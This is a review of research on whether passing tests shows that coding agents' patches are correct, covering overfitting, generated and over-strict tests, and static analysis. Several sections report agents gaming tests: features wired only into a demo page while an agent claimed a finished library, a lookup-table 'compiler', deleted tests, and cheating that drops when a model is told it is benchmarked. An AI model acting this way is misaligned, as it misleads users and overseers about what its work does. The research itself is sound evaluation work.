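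Researchers knew that wrong patches could pass tests long before coding agents existed. Older repair programs tried many small changes to faulty code and kept a version that passed the tests. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. In a later collection of 1,988 passing patches, only 83 were correct. Fixes by novice programmers also overfitted to the tests. Language models do far better because they usually start from a sensible idea of what the code should do, but an agent that edits until the tests pass can still stop at a wrong fix.

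### When the model writes the test

Issues rarely come with a test, so an agent usually has to write its own. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably passing such a test indicates a correct patch. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 449 tasks from SWE-benchVerified. For each task, they used one tool to generate a patch and another, running the same model, to generate a reproduction test from the issue. They then ran the benchmark's own tests on the patches that passed the generated tests.

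Claude's first patch passed the generated test on 229 tasks, but 50 of those patches failed the benchmark's tests. On the other 220 tasks, Claude had up to 15 rounds to revise the patch or the test. This produced 22 more patches that passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the benchmark's tests.

| Model | Stage | Passed the generated test | Of those, failed the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
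| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First patch | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | First patch | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The revisions gave Claude a net gain of only five correctly solved tasks out of 449. Eight of the revised patches were correct, but one of them had already been correct before revision, and the revisions broke two other correct patches.

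Hiding the test from Claude did not stop wrong patches from passing, because the model could still use the pass or fail result to decide when to stop. When Claude could see only that result, 18 revised patches passed, and 13 of them were wrong. With other hints also removed, such as which line seemed to be at fault, 14 passed, and 8 of them were wrong.

In a final experiment, the researchers showed each model the benchmark's real tests for the new behaviour. Claude's patches passed those tests on 223 tasks, but 13 of the passing patches (5.8%) broke something that had worked before. The figure for GPT-4o was 11.3%. Even a perfect reproduction test therefore can't replace regression tests.

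Some patches counted as wrong in these figures may be correct, because the benchmark's tests reject some valid fixes. The researchers also did not separate cases where the generated test was poor from cases where the patch was poor.

### The JSON example

One of the tasks concerned Django's admin site, where staff view and edit a website's data. Django can store values as JSON, a text format that uses double quotes, but the admin site displayed read-only JSON values in Python notation, with single quotes. The issue gave one example, in which `{"foo": "bar"}` appeared as `{'foo': 'bar'}`.

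The generated test covered only that example. The model's first patch failed the test, so the model wrote a new version, which passed. The new version converts the value to JSON text and, if the conversion fails, shows the placeholder that Django uses for an empty field.

The benchmark's test tries four values. One of them can't become JSON, because its key is a pair of letters and JSON keys have to be text. The test passes only if the site still shows that value in Python notation. With the revised patch, the site shows the placeholder instead, so the field would look empty to staff even though it contains data.

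The issue doesn't mention values that can't be converted to JSON. The model still wrote code to handle a failed conversion, but the generated test never ran that code. Changed code that the tests never run can be a warning sign, though a weak one. On average, the generated tests ran 95% of the changed lines in Claude's correct patches and 90% in its overfitted ones.

### Newer agents and larger tasks

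Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o also build software that passes the available tests without doing what the user asked. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's Copilot CLI a working data table for web pages and asked it to rebuild the table in another framework, as a library that other programs could reuse. They ran it nine times with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine times with GPT-5.5. A library shows nothing on screen by itself, so the 222 tests examined a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

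In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. It delivered real but unfinished libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, it could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not their code. The agent used the tests in 11 of these runs and passed 221 or 222 every time.

In seven of those 11 runs, however, at least one main feature, such as sorting or selecting rows, worked only in the demonstration page. The library's version was missing or unused. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns in one of the runs, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they made the same change in a run where the page used the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed. One agent reported that it had built the table with sorting, selection and resizing, but its whole program was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library.

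GPT-5.5 did this in all five runs in which it used the tests, and Claude did it in two of six. In some runs, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In those runs, Claude built working libraries, but GPT-5.5 did not in either of the two where it used the tests. These results cover one task and two models, so they don't show how common the problem is.

An agent can also build parts that pass their own tests but don't work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system's core. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features in ways the specification required. Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. With Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the average gap between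 visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points.

One database passed every visible test and only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but it failed when a query joined employees to their departments and then grouped the result by a column from the join. The grouping code couldn't find that column.

Adding tests helped only sometimes. Visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on a task to build a compiler. The agent may have known how to make the database's features work together but had no reason to until the tests required it, whereas the compiler was hard to get right even with the extra tests.

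An agent that scores lower on hidden test cases than on visible ones hasn't necessarily overfitted, since the hidden cases may be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, checks for this on a building-design task by scoring the best known designs on both sets of cases. The agents' scores fell further than those designs' scores, but about half of the extra drop was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

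Its review of failed attempts also points to inadequate testing by the agent, a simpler cause than clever exploitation of the tests. On five of the seven tasks where visible scores were the poorest guide to hidden ones, the agent failed mainly because it never tried its work on cases like the hidden ones. On one of these tasks, Claude Opus stopped about an hour early without trying larger or unfamiliar workloads.

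Other agents did tailor their work to the cases they could see. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents. Eleven of the runs that built an agent from scratch finished with at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved an existing agent by making it look for keywords in each request and follow a ready-made plan for the matching type of task. This raised the agent's score on the visible cases by 59.4 points but lowered its hidden score by 15.1.

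### Overfitting and tampering

An agent can overfit to tests without intending to cheat. The database's author could have believed that it was finished, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of cheating. It looks for more direct signs, such as code that copies values from the visible tests. One of the compilers in *SpecBench* is a clear case of cheating. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answers. This "compiler" scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% and 43%, but the software managing the run kept the version with the higher visible score.

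Tampering means interfering with the tests themselves, for example by deleting a failing test or marking it to be skipped. It seems rare in ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) ran four agents on 20 small applications and found no added skip markers and no project that passed while its original tests failed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that of 472 speed improvements in which agents changed test files, three removed tests. That count would miss changes to expected results, such as changing a year from 2045 to 1945. Cheating of all kinds is more common on tasks that researchers design to tempt the agent. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating on one such benchmark in about 30% of runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and 10% by Claude Fable 5.2. On one task, Fable's rate fell from 34% to 7% when it was told in the prompt that the task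 was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, so a low rate on a benchmark may not carry over to real work.

### A test that passes for the wrong reason

A test can also check something slightly different from what its name or author suggests. Programs often hold text in memory and send it to the screen in batches, and "flushing" sends it at once. Django's commands print their messages through a wrapper around the real output. Calling the wrapper's flush function had no effect, and the task was to make it work. The official test does four things in order:

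1. It writes "Working..." to the wrapper.
2. It flushes the wrapper.
3. It writes "OK".
4. It checks whether the real output has received a flush at any point.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examined how two small open models handled this task. Qwen3-Coder-30B added a flush to the wrapper's write function but left the wrapper's flush function unchanged. The writes in steps 1 and 3 now flush the real output, so the check in step 4 succeeds even though step 2 still does nothing. Devstral Small 2 made the wrapper pass the flush on to the real output, as the official fix does. Both patches pass the test, so passing it doesn't show that the flush function works.

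Gao then wrote a stricter check, which clears the record of earlier flushes just before it flushes the wrapper. Devstral's patch and the official fix passed, and Qwen's failed. A user might not notice the difference on screen, because with Qwen's patch every message appears as soon as the program writes it. More seriously, Qwen's patch raises an error whenever the program writes to an output that accepts text but has no flush function. Such outputs worked before the patch.

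The official fix still passed the test when Gao removed step 2, the explicit flush, apparently because Python flushes an output when the program has finished with it. A reviewer who read the test would probably assume that it checks this step, because the call is in the code.

In another Django task, Qwen's patch corrected the order of one kind of list and passed all six of the study's final checks. But when sorting by a related record, the patched code used an internal identifier instead of that record's own sort order, such as a rating. Django already had tests that catch this error, but they weren't among the six.

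The study covers 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks by these two small models, and Gao chose cases to explain how checks mislead. The study can't show how often this happens with a leading model.

### How often are passing patches wrong?

SWE-bench Verified also runs only the test files that the project's developers changed along with their own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* ran the projects' complete test suites on 877 passing patches from three tools and found that 68 of them (7.8%) were wrong.

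To find errors that no existing test covers, the researchers had a language model compare each patch with the reference patch and write a test that only one of them would pass. They found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference patch.

The issue may allow both behaviours, so a difference is not always an error. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong, four correct and 51 uncertain. Together with the failures in the complete test suites, these results suggest that about 11% of passing patches were wrong and that the tools' resolve rates were about six percentage points too high. The estimate counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong, so the true figure could be higher.

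One of the wrong patches passed the tests by skipping a faulty check in SymPy. The check is meant to reject points with imaginary coordinates, but when a user switched off automatic evaluation, it treated every coordinate as imaginary and rejected even the ordinary point (1, 2). The patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted (1, 2) but also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The reference patch corrects the check.

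Stronger tests reject a larger share of more recent patches. Wu and colleagues' SWE-ABS project added tests to SWE-bench Verified, including some written to catch plausible mistakes. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%.

The added SWE-ABS tests catch more errors, but they still misjudge some patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 60 Django patches that these tests had rejected and found that eight were correct, mostly because a new test required a detail that the issue never specified. It also rechecked 30 patches that had passed the tests and found that three were wrong.

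### Would the project accept the patch?

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter it, may reject a patch that works. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 patches that five AI models had written for scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests.

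That figure allows for some inconsistency among reviewers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore counted a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose patches were approved 34% of the time would score 50%.

The maintainers would reject some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could catch. They would reject others that worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5's patches had more of these quality problems than the Anthropic models' patches did. So the finding that half would be rejected doesn't mean that half were wrong.

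The review was harsher than normal practice because the agents, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments and try again. However, the maintainers also ignored missing tests, which made the review more lenient. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

### When the tests reject a correct fix

Developers write tests to confirm that their own fix works, so the tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. In one Django task, the requested fix was to stop a form for choosing dates from crashing when someone submitted an enormous year. The hidden test requires the form to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that stops the crash by returning the submitted values, as the form already does with other invalid dates, fails the test.

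*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) searched all of SWE-bench Verified for over-strict tests, which reject some reasonable fixes. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue and its tests and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). The paper also tested this method on tasks that people had already assessed. Together, the models caught 89% of the tasks with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

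The 30 best agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. To find out whether the tests caused the lower score, the researchers had Claude loosen the test requirements that the issue didn't support. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass with the reference patch. The researchers then ran them on 2,186 patches that had originally failed only the tests of the new behaviour, and 1,331 (61%) passed.

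The share of those patches that were correct is probably below 61%, because loosening any test lets some wrong patches through. When the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

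If all 1,331 patches were correct, each of the 30 agents would have solved 33 to 60 more tasks out of 500, raising its score by 6.6 to 12 percentage points. Correcting for wrong patches that passed lowers scores by six points. The two corrections can't simply be added, because they come from different agents and the larger one is an upper limit.

METR's maintainers found much less evidence of over-strict tests. They reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. This may be partly because they were judging whether to accept a patch, and they rejected many working ones too. In addition, Aggarwal and Hu looked only at tasks whose tests they already suspected.

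An over-strict test can be fixed by adding the missing requirement to the task instead of loosening the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) took this approach when revising another benchmark. The instructions had to mention any behaviour that the developers' patch had added and a hidden test checked, but not how to program it. The revision corrected unstated requirements in 25 tasks and set aside 32 tasks because their tests were too weak to show whether a patch was right.

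## How much do focused tests help?

A focused test is good at showing that a patch changed the reported behaviour, but much less reliable for deciding whether the patch is right. Tests written by leading models reject most wrong patches and also many correct ones.

### The procedure

The usual way to use a focused test has five steps, and each can expose a different mistake.

| Step | Mistake it can expose |
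|---|---|
| Write a test for the reported behaviour | The agent can't say what the correct result would be |
| Run it on the unrepaired code and see it fail for the expected reason | The test doesn't reproduce the bug, or the suspected cause is wrong |
| Edit the code, then see the test pass | The edit had no effect on the bug |
| Run the existing tests nearest the change | The edit broke something close by |
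| Run the full suite | The edit broke something elsewhere |

The test's first failure is useful only if the bug causes it. In the sports club example, the test should fail because the program stored 2048 instead of 1948. If it fails because it can't find its sample membership list, the agent has learned nothing about the bug. A result of "success" can also mislead, because someone may mistake a skipped test for a pass. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues recommend recording which tests ran and how each one ended.

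Even when every step goes as planned, a test that goes from failing to passing shows only that it distinguishes the old program from the new one. The test may cover a single example, and its expected result may be wrong.

### A weak test and a strong test

A test that checks only whether an imported birth date of 12/05/48 becomes 1948 is weak, because at least four wrong patches pass it.

A stronger test adds three more checks:

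| Check | Expected year | On the unrepaired code | Wrong patch it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import a birth date of 12/05/48 | 1948 | Fails | Rejecting two-digit years |
| Enter a birth date of 12/05/52 in the sign-up form | 1952 | Fails | Repairing only the import, or adding a special case for 48 |
| Import a birth date of 12/05/15 | 2015 | Passes | Moving every imported birth date back a century |
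| Read a membership expiry date of 12/05/45 | 2045 | Passes | Lowering the threshold to 30 |

The test should also set the date that the program treats as today. Otherwise it will start to fail in 2048, when 12/05/48 could be a baby's birth date.

All four checks use the program as staff would and look at the stored date. A test that called the parser directly with an option named `birth_date` would fail on a correct patch that gave the option another name.

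### Tests written after the fix

A model that writes a test after the code has that code in its prompt and may take the expected result from it. An agent that has lowered the sports club's threshold might write a test that expects 1945 for the expiry date. The test would pass, and it would fail if someone later fixed the bug.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty solutions to small programming tasks and left out those with the most obvious faults. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. The models detected about 14% of the faults when they wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and about 25% when they wrote them in a new conversation with only the task description.

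The better tests probably did better because their expected results were more accurate. There weren't more of them, they didn't run noticeably more of the code, and they often triggered the faulty behaviour less. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not close the gap. Neither did showing them the description alongside the code, which raised detection by only about two percentage points over the code alone.

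The tasks were much smaller than real issues, and the models were not the strongest available. The experiment is also better evidence about the effect of what is in the model's context than about the order of the work. An agent that has already written its fix could still get much of the benefit by starting a new session that includes the issue but not the patch.

Agents working on real issues often write their tests late. Goel and colleagues traced 5,439 successful patches in which an agent had edited tests. In 52.0% of them, the agent wrote all of the tests after its last necessary change to the code. Only 8.7% had a record of a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. That share was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, yet Opus solved more of the benchmark. The count covers only tests in the final patch, so it misses temporary scripts that an agent used to reproduce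 the bug and then deleted.

A harness can partly make up for this by running each new test on the original code. If a test for the reported bug passes there, it doesn't reproduce the bug. This check works no matter when the agent wrote the test, but it can't show that the test's expected result is right.

### How many bugs do agents' tests catch?

Agents' tests help protect code that already works. Goel and colleagues ran three sets of tests on the patches where they had planted small bugs.

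| Tests | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own tests for the task | 77.1% |

The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, or 5.2% of the total. The figure for existing tests covers only the test files that the agent had edited, so it would probably be higher for a project's full suite.

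These bugs were small artificial changes, such as a different number or a deleted line, in code that already solved the issue. The results therefore show how well the tests would catch bugs introduced later, but not how often a test would reveal that the agent had misread the issue.

### Can generated tests tell right patches from wrong ones?

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly. It contains 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches that agents wrote for them. Of these patches, 27,749 had passed the official tests for their task and 54,830 had failed. For each task, an agent writes its own tests for the issue, and the researchers run them on every patch.

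| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks judged without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% |

The last column is a strict standard, because a task has 133 patches on average and misjudging even one counts as a failure. The differences between the top three models in that column could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met the usual standard for a good reproduction test, failing on the unrepaired code and passing with the reference patch, on 59.29% of tasks. On most of those tasks, they still misjudged at least one patch.

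The tasks are harder than average because the researchers removed issues that all of their trial agents could reproduce. Results also depended on where the tasks came from. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted 79.19% of correct patches for issues from SWE-bench Multilingual, but only 34.26% of those for the larger tasks from DeepSWE.

In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed more than one network address for the server to use. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the unrepaired code and passed with the reference patch. However, it also passed with a patch that fails the official tests, because only the official tests check the order of the addresses. It failed with a correct patch because it required an error message when the list was empty, which the official tests don't require.

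The issue doesn't mention either behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's test was too strict about the empty list. But the official tests may be too strict about the order, so the "wrong" patch may have been a reasonable fix. Across all patches for this task, the generated test rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

A test can also be too strict about how the code works. In the Redis database, scripts sometimes passed large numbers in scientific notation to a command that accepts only plain whole numbers. One correct patch changed the code that runs scripts, and another changed a library that converts numbers to text. A test that checks for a call to a particular function might accept only one of these patches, while a test that runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both.

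### What happens when tests filter patches?

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 patches, of which 700 are correct, and a harness keeps only those that pass the generated tests. With the average rates from *SWEPatchTest*, the results would be:

| | Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol | Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches kept | 351 | 535 |
| Wrong patches kept | 34 | 78 |
| Share of kept patches that are correct | 91% | 87% |
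| Correct patches discarded | 349 (50%) | 165 (24%) |

Both filters improve on the original 70%. GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter tests leave slightly better patches but discard more than twice as many correct ones. That may be acceptable if it is easy to make another attempt, but it is a poor trade-off if a person has to examine every rejected patch.

A rejection here is weak evidence that a patch is wrong. More than half of the patches that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would discard are correct (349 of 615). If 90% of the original patches were correct, about five in six of the discarded ones would be correct too. As an agent gets better at writing patches, a larger share of the failures come from wrong generated tests, so it makes sense to compare the failed expectation with the issue before changing the code.

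This calculation is only an illustration, because the rates are averages across very different tasks. The tests may accept every correct patch on one task and reject them all on another, where no number of new attempts will help. The number of wrong patches kept is an upper limit, since some test runs ended without a clear result and counted as neither acceptance nor rejection. But the patches in the benchmark came from many models, and an agent's own tests may be worse at catching its own mistakes, because the tests and the mistakes can come from the same misreading.

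### Stronger kinds of test

A property-based test generates many inputs and checks that a rule holds for all of them. For the sports club, the rule might be that no stored birth date is in the future. The test could try every two-digit year and find that the lowered threshold turns the year in 12/05/28 into 2028, a case neither earlier test includes.

The rule still has to be strong enough to catch wrong fixes. A patch that moved every imported birth date back a century would satisfy this rule against future dates, even though it would record a child born in 2015 as born in 1915. Also requiring dates to fall within the last hundred years would expose that patch.

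Models have had trouble writing good rules. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes earlier work in which models often wrote rules that were false or trivial, such as a rule that a function returns the right type of value. More recent results are better. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), Naziri, Qin and colleagues used two model-based tools to test ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports. The programs' maintainers confirmed 65 of the rest and fixed 23. This shows that models can write rules that find real bugs, but not how often their rules are right.

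Another approach is to write two sets of tests, one for what must change and one for what must stay the same. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* describes how Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, does this. Its example is a program that stores values in a branching structure called a tree. The program crashed when deleting a value, but only if the tree had a particular shape.

Kiro first writes down which trees trigger the bug and what a correct deletion would do, and the user can correct this description. It then writes tests for those trees and runs them on the unrepaired code, where they should fail with the predicted error. If they pass, or fail with a different error, Kiro looks for another cause before editing anything. Next it writes tests that record how the program handles all other trees, which should pass. After the repair, Kiro reruns both sets unchanged, and all should pass. Both sets are property-based,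 so they can cover hundreds of random trees.

The sports club's stronger test already has this form. Its first two checks describe what must change, and its last two describe what must stay the same. The agent can put a behavior in the wrong group. If it believes the bug affects only imports, it will treat the sign-up form as working correctly, record that the form stores 2048, and write a test that requires it to keep doing so. Kiro's review step gives the user a chance to catch this, but the company has published no measurements of how well the method works. It also says that rules for speed and for the timing of simultaneous operations are harder to write.

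A third option is to get the test from a source that hasn't seen the fix. This can be a new session of the same model, although Wu and colleagues point out that a new test can still be based on the same interpretation as the faulty patch. The user is a better source for what the program should do. The sports club's secretary can supply five dates from the old list and the correct year for each without knowing any programming.

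### Does a test-first workflow help?

Telling agents to write more tests has not clearly helped them solve more issues. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran four models on SWE-bench Verified. They told two models that often skipped writing test files to write at least one, and two that nearly always wrote them to stop. They then compared the results with published runs that used the original prompt.

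| Model | New instruction | Solved with the original prompt | Solved with the new prompt | Change in text read by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

Chance could explain all the differences in solved issues. But each model ran only once per prompt, and the results for Kimi are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out code on the command line. The experiment shows that two of the models put a lot of work into test files without a detectable benefit, but it doesn't show that testing is useless.

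The contents of those files may help explain this. Many were closer to experiments than to tests. When Claude Opus 4.5 solved an issue and wrote test files for it, those files together contained an average of about 20 statements that print a value and five that check one. Printing a wrong value doesn't make a test fail, so the agent has to notice the error itself. Depending on the model, 51.5% to 59.7% of checks required one exact result, which is appropriate when the issue specifies that result but can otherwise reject a correct fix.

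*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) suggests that testing built into the harness may matter more than the tests a model chooses to write. Chen and colleagues did not test this idea, but an experiment by Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (*TDAD*, 2026) gives it some support. They ran a small open model on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with three sets of instructions. The first was the default prompt, the second told the agent to write tests before the code, and the third added a map showing which existing tests cover each source file. A program builds this map from file names, function calls and imports, and the agent searches it after an edit to find the tests to run.

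| Instructions | Issues solved | Working tests broken | Patches that broke at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 31 | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 30.2% |
| Test-first | 31 | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 33.3% |
| Test-first with a map | 29 | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) | 33.3% |

The researchers conclude that telling an agent which tests to run matters more than giving it a procedure for testing. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Three patches accounted for 603 of the 799 tests broken under the test-first instructions, and one patch accounted for 322 of the 562 broken under the default prompt. The share of patches that broke something hardly changed, so the large differences in the number of broken tests depend on a few patches that broke nearly everything.

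Agents may gain more from revising their tests than from writing them first. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent that wrote its tests before the code did slightly better than one that went straight to the code. It did better still when it could revise both the code and the tests after seeing the results, and it also did better than a version that could revise only the code. This fits the finding that generated tests reject many correct patches, since an agent that can't change a wrong test has to change correct code to satisfy it.

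But an agent that can change its tests can also weaken a test that exposes a real bug. A harness could allow a change only when the agent cites the part of the issue that contradicts the test's original expected result, and could keep both versions of the test for a reviewer. Neither experiment included these safeguards.

The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that neither writing tests before the code nor writing them after is generally better. It notes that tests may improve an agent's score by making the goal clearer, helping the agent choose among several patches, or prompting it to revise a bad one. Only making the goal clearer depends on writing the test before the code.

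## What can static analysis catch, and what does it miss?

Static analysis finds code that can't run or that breaks a written rule, but it can't determine whether the code does what the issue requires. In experiments, it has helped agents produce more code that compiles and follows project rules. The evidence that it helps them resolve more issues is much weaker.

### What each kind of tool detects

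A syntax check confirms that a file follows the grammar of its programming language. It would reject this function because the second line has no closing bracket:

```python
def read_year(text):
    day, month, year = text.split("/"
    return int(year)
```

The next example has valid syntax, so Python loads it normally, but the program crashes when it calls the function, because the last line misspells `year`:

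```python
def read_year(text):
    year = int(text[-2:])
    return 1900 + yaer
```

If an agent misspells `year` as `yaer`, a linter reports that `yaer` is undefined. Linters also report unused imports, which are code that a file loads from elsewhere but never uses. Unused imports are often harmless, but they can mean that the agent wrote a new function and forgot to call it.

A type checker compares how the program uses each value with the type the code declares for it. In this example, the function returns a date, or `None` if the text isn't a valid date (the dots stand for the rest of its code):

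```python
def read_date(text: str, is_birth_date: bool) -> date | None: ...
born = read_date("12/05/48")
print(born.year)
```

The second line leaves out an argument. Even with the argument added, the third line would crash on an invalid date, because `None` has no year. A type checker can find both mistakes without a test that triggers them.

A type checker could help with the sports club's import-only fix. If the agent makes the birth-date option required, the checker will report every call that leaves it out, including the one in the sign-up form. If the option is off by default, the sign-up form's call is still valid and the checker reports nothing.

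Other tools enforce rules about which parts of a program may import which. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a developer's account on Martin Fowler's website, describes such rules for a dashboard the developer rebuilt with agents. For example, code that fetches data from outside services may not import the code that coordinates those requests. The agent broke the rules a handful of times and corrected itself after seeing the reports. But the rules cover only imports, file names and folders, so they did not detect that three parts of the program contained almost identical code. A language model found the duplication in a later review.

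Security scanners differ in how deeply they analyze code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) contrast Bandit and Semgrep, which mostly match risky patterns in the code, with CodeQL, which can trace data from one function to another. Suppose the sports club's search box passes whatever a visitor types through two functions and into a database command. A visitor could then type a command instead of a name. A data-flow scanner can follow the text from the box to the database and report the danger. It relies on lists of where untrusted data enters and where it can do harm, so it can miss a route if either end isn't listed.

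### When the agent sees the findings

After each edit to a Python file, Fan and colleagues' harness runs ruff or pyflakes, two fast linters, or falls back on a syntax check, and adds the findings to the result of the edit. The agent can then correct a misspelt name before using a step to run tests. The researchers didn't measure how much this helps, because they kept the feature fixed while varying other parts of the harness. Agents that had only shell commands lost these reports, but they also lost the file tools, so the effect of the reports can't be separated out.

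A harness can also reject edits that fail a static check. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness that discards an edit if the linter finds a major error, then shows the agent the error and asks it to try again. This suits syntax errors, but stricter checks can block legitimate work. For example, an agent may add a call to a new function before it writes the function, so the program is briefly broken between two correct edits.

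*Trellis*, a system by Du, Ou and colleagues (2026), runs a compiler while the model is still writing an edit. If the compiler finds an error, Trellis has the model rewrite the edit from an earlier point, though it tolerates some errors that look like part of a larger change. If rewriting doesn't work, Trellis lets the edit through with an error report, unless the edit contains a new syntax error.

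The dashboard's developer runs the type checker, linter, import rules and security scanner while the agent works, then again on a clean system after merging the change. The second run is useful because the first misses some changes. In experiments by Du and colleagues, about 5% to 10% of file changes came from shell commands that Trellis could not intercept.

### Does the feedback help agents resolve issues?

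Few experiments have compared agents with and without static analysis on real issues. Yang and colleagues did so in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent resolved 18.0% with the linter and 15.0% without it, a difference of nine tasks, which could be due to chance. The linter reported errors and also blocked bad edits, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

On the full benchmark, the linter rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of that model's runs. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after one rejection. Current models make fewer editing mistakes, so a linter probably helps them less.

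The best recent evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who tested three open models on 318 tasks in C, C++ and TypeScript, with five runs per task. Without Trellis, 24% to 37% of runs that produced a patch introduced a compiler error at some point, depending on the model. Of the runs with an error, 30% to 74% still had one in the final patch. Sometimes the agent never compiled the file after breaking it.

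The next table shows the results without Trellis and then with it.

| Model | Changed files that compile | Tests passed | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 84.4% → 94.9% | 61.2% → 68.0% | 11.2% → 12.6% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 88.4% → 93.9% | 65.8% → 68.9% | 21.6% → 21.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.3% → 98.9% | 73.4% → 75.4% | 31.3% → 32.6% |

More files compiled and more tests passed with all three models. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, though the changes in the number of resolved issues could be. The models wrote only 1% to 6% more text, partly because catching an error early avoids a longer repair later.

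Gemma's results suggest why the last column barely changes. Even without Trellis, almost all of its files compiled, but it resolved less than a third of the issues, so compiler errors in its own files can explain only a small part of its failures. These results also combine the effects of feedback and rewriting. When the researchers restarted the smallest model from points where an error had occurred, adding rewriting to the feedback raised the share of files that compiled from 73.9% to 81.8% but did not resolve more issues.

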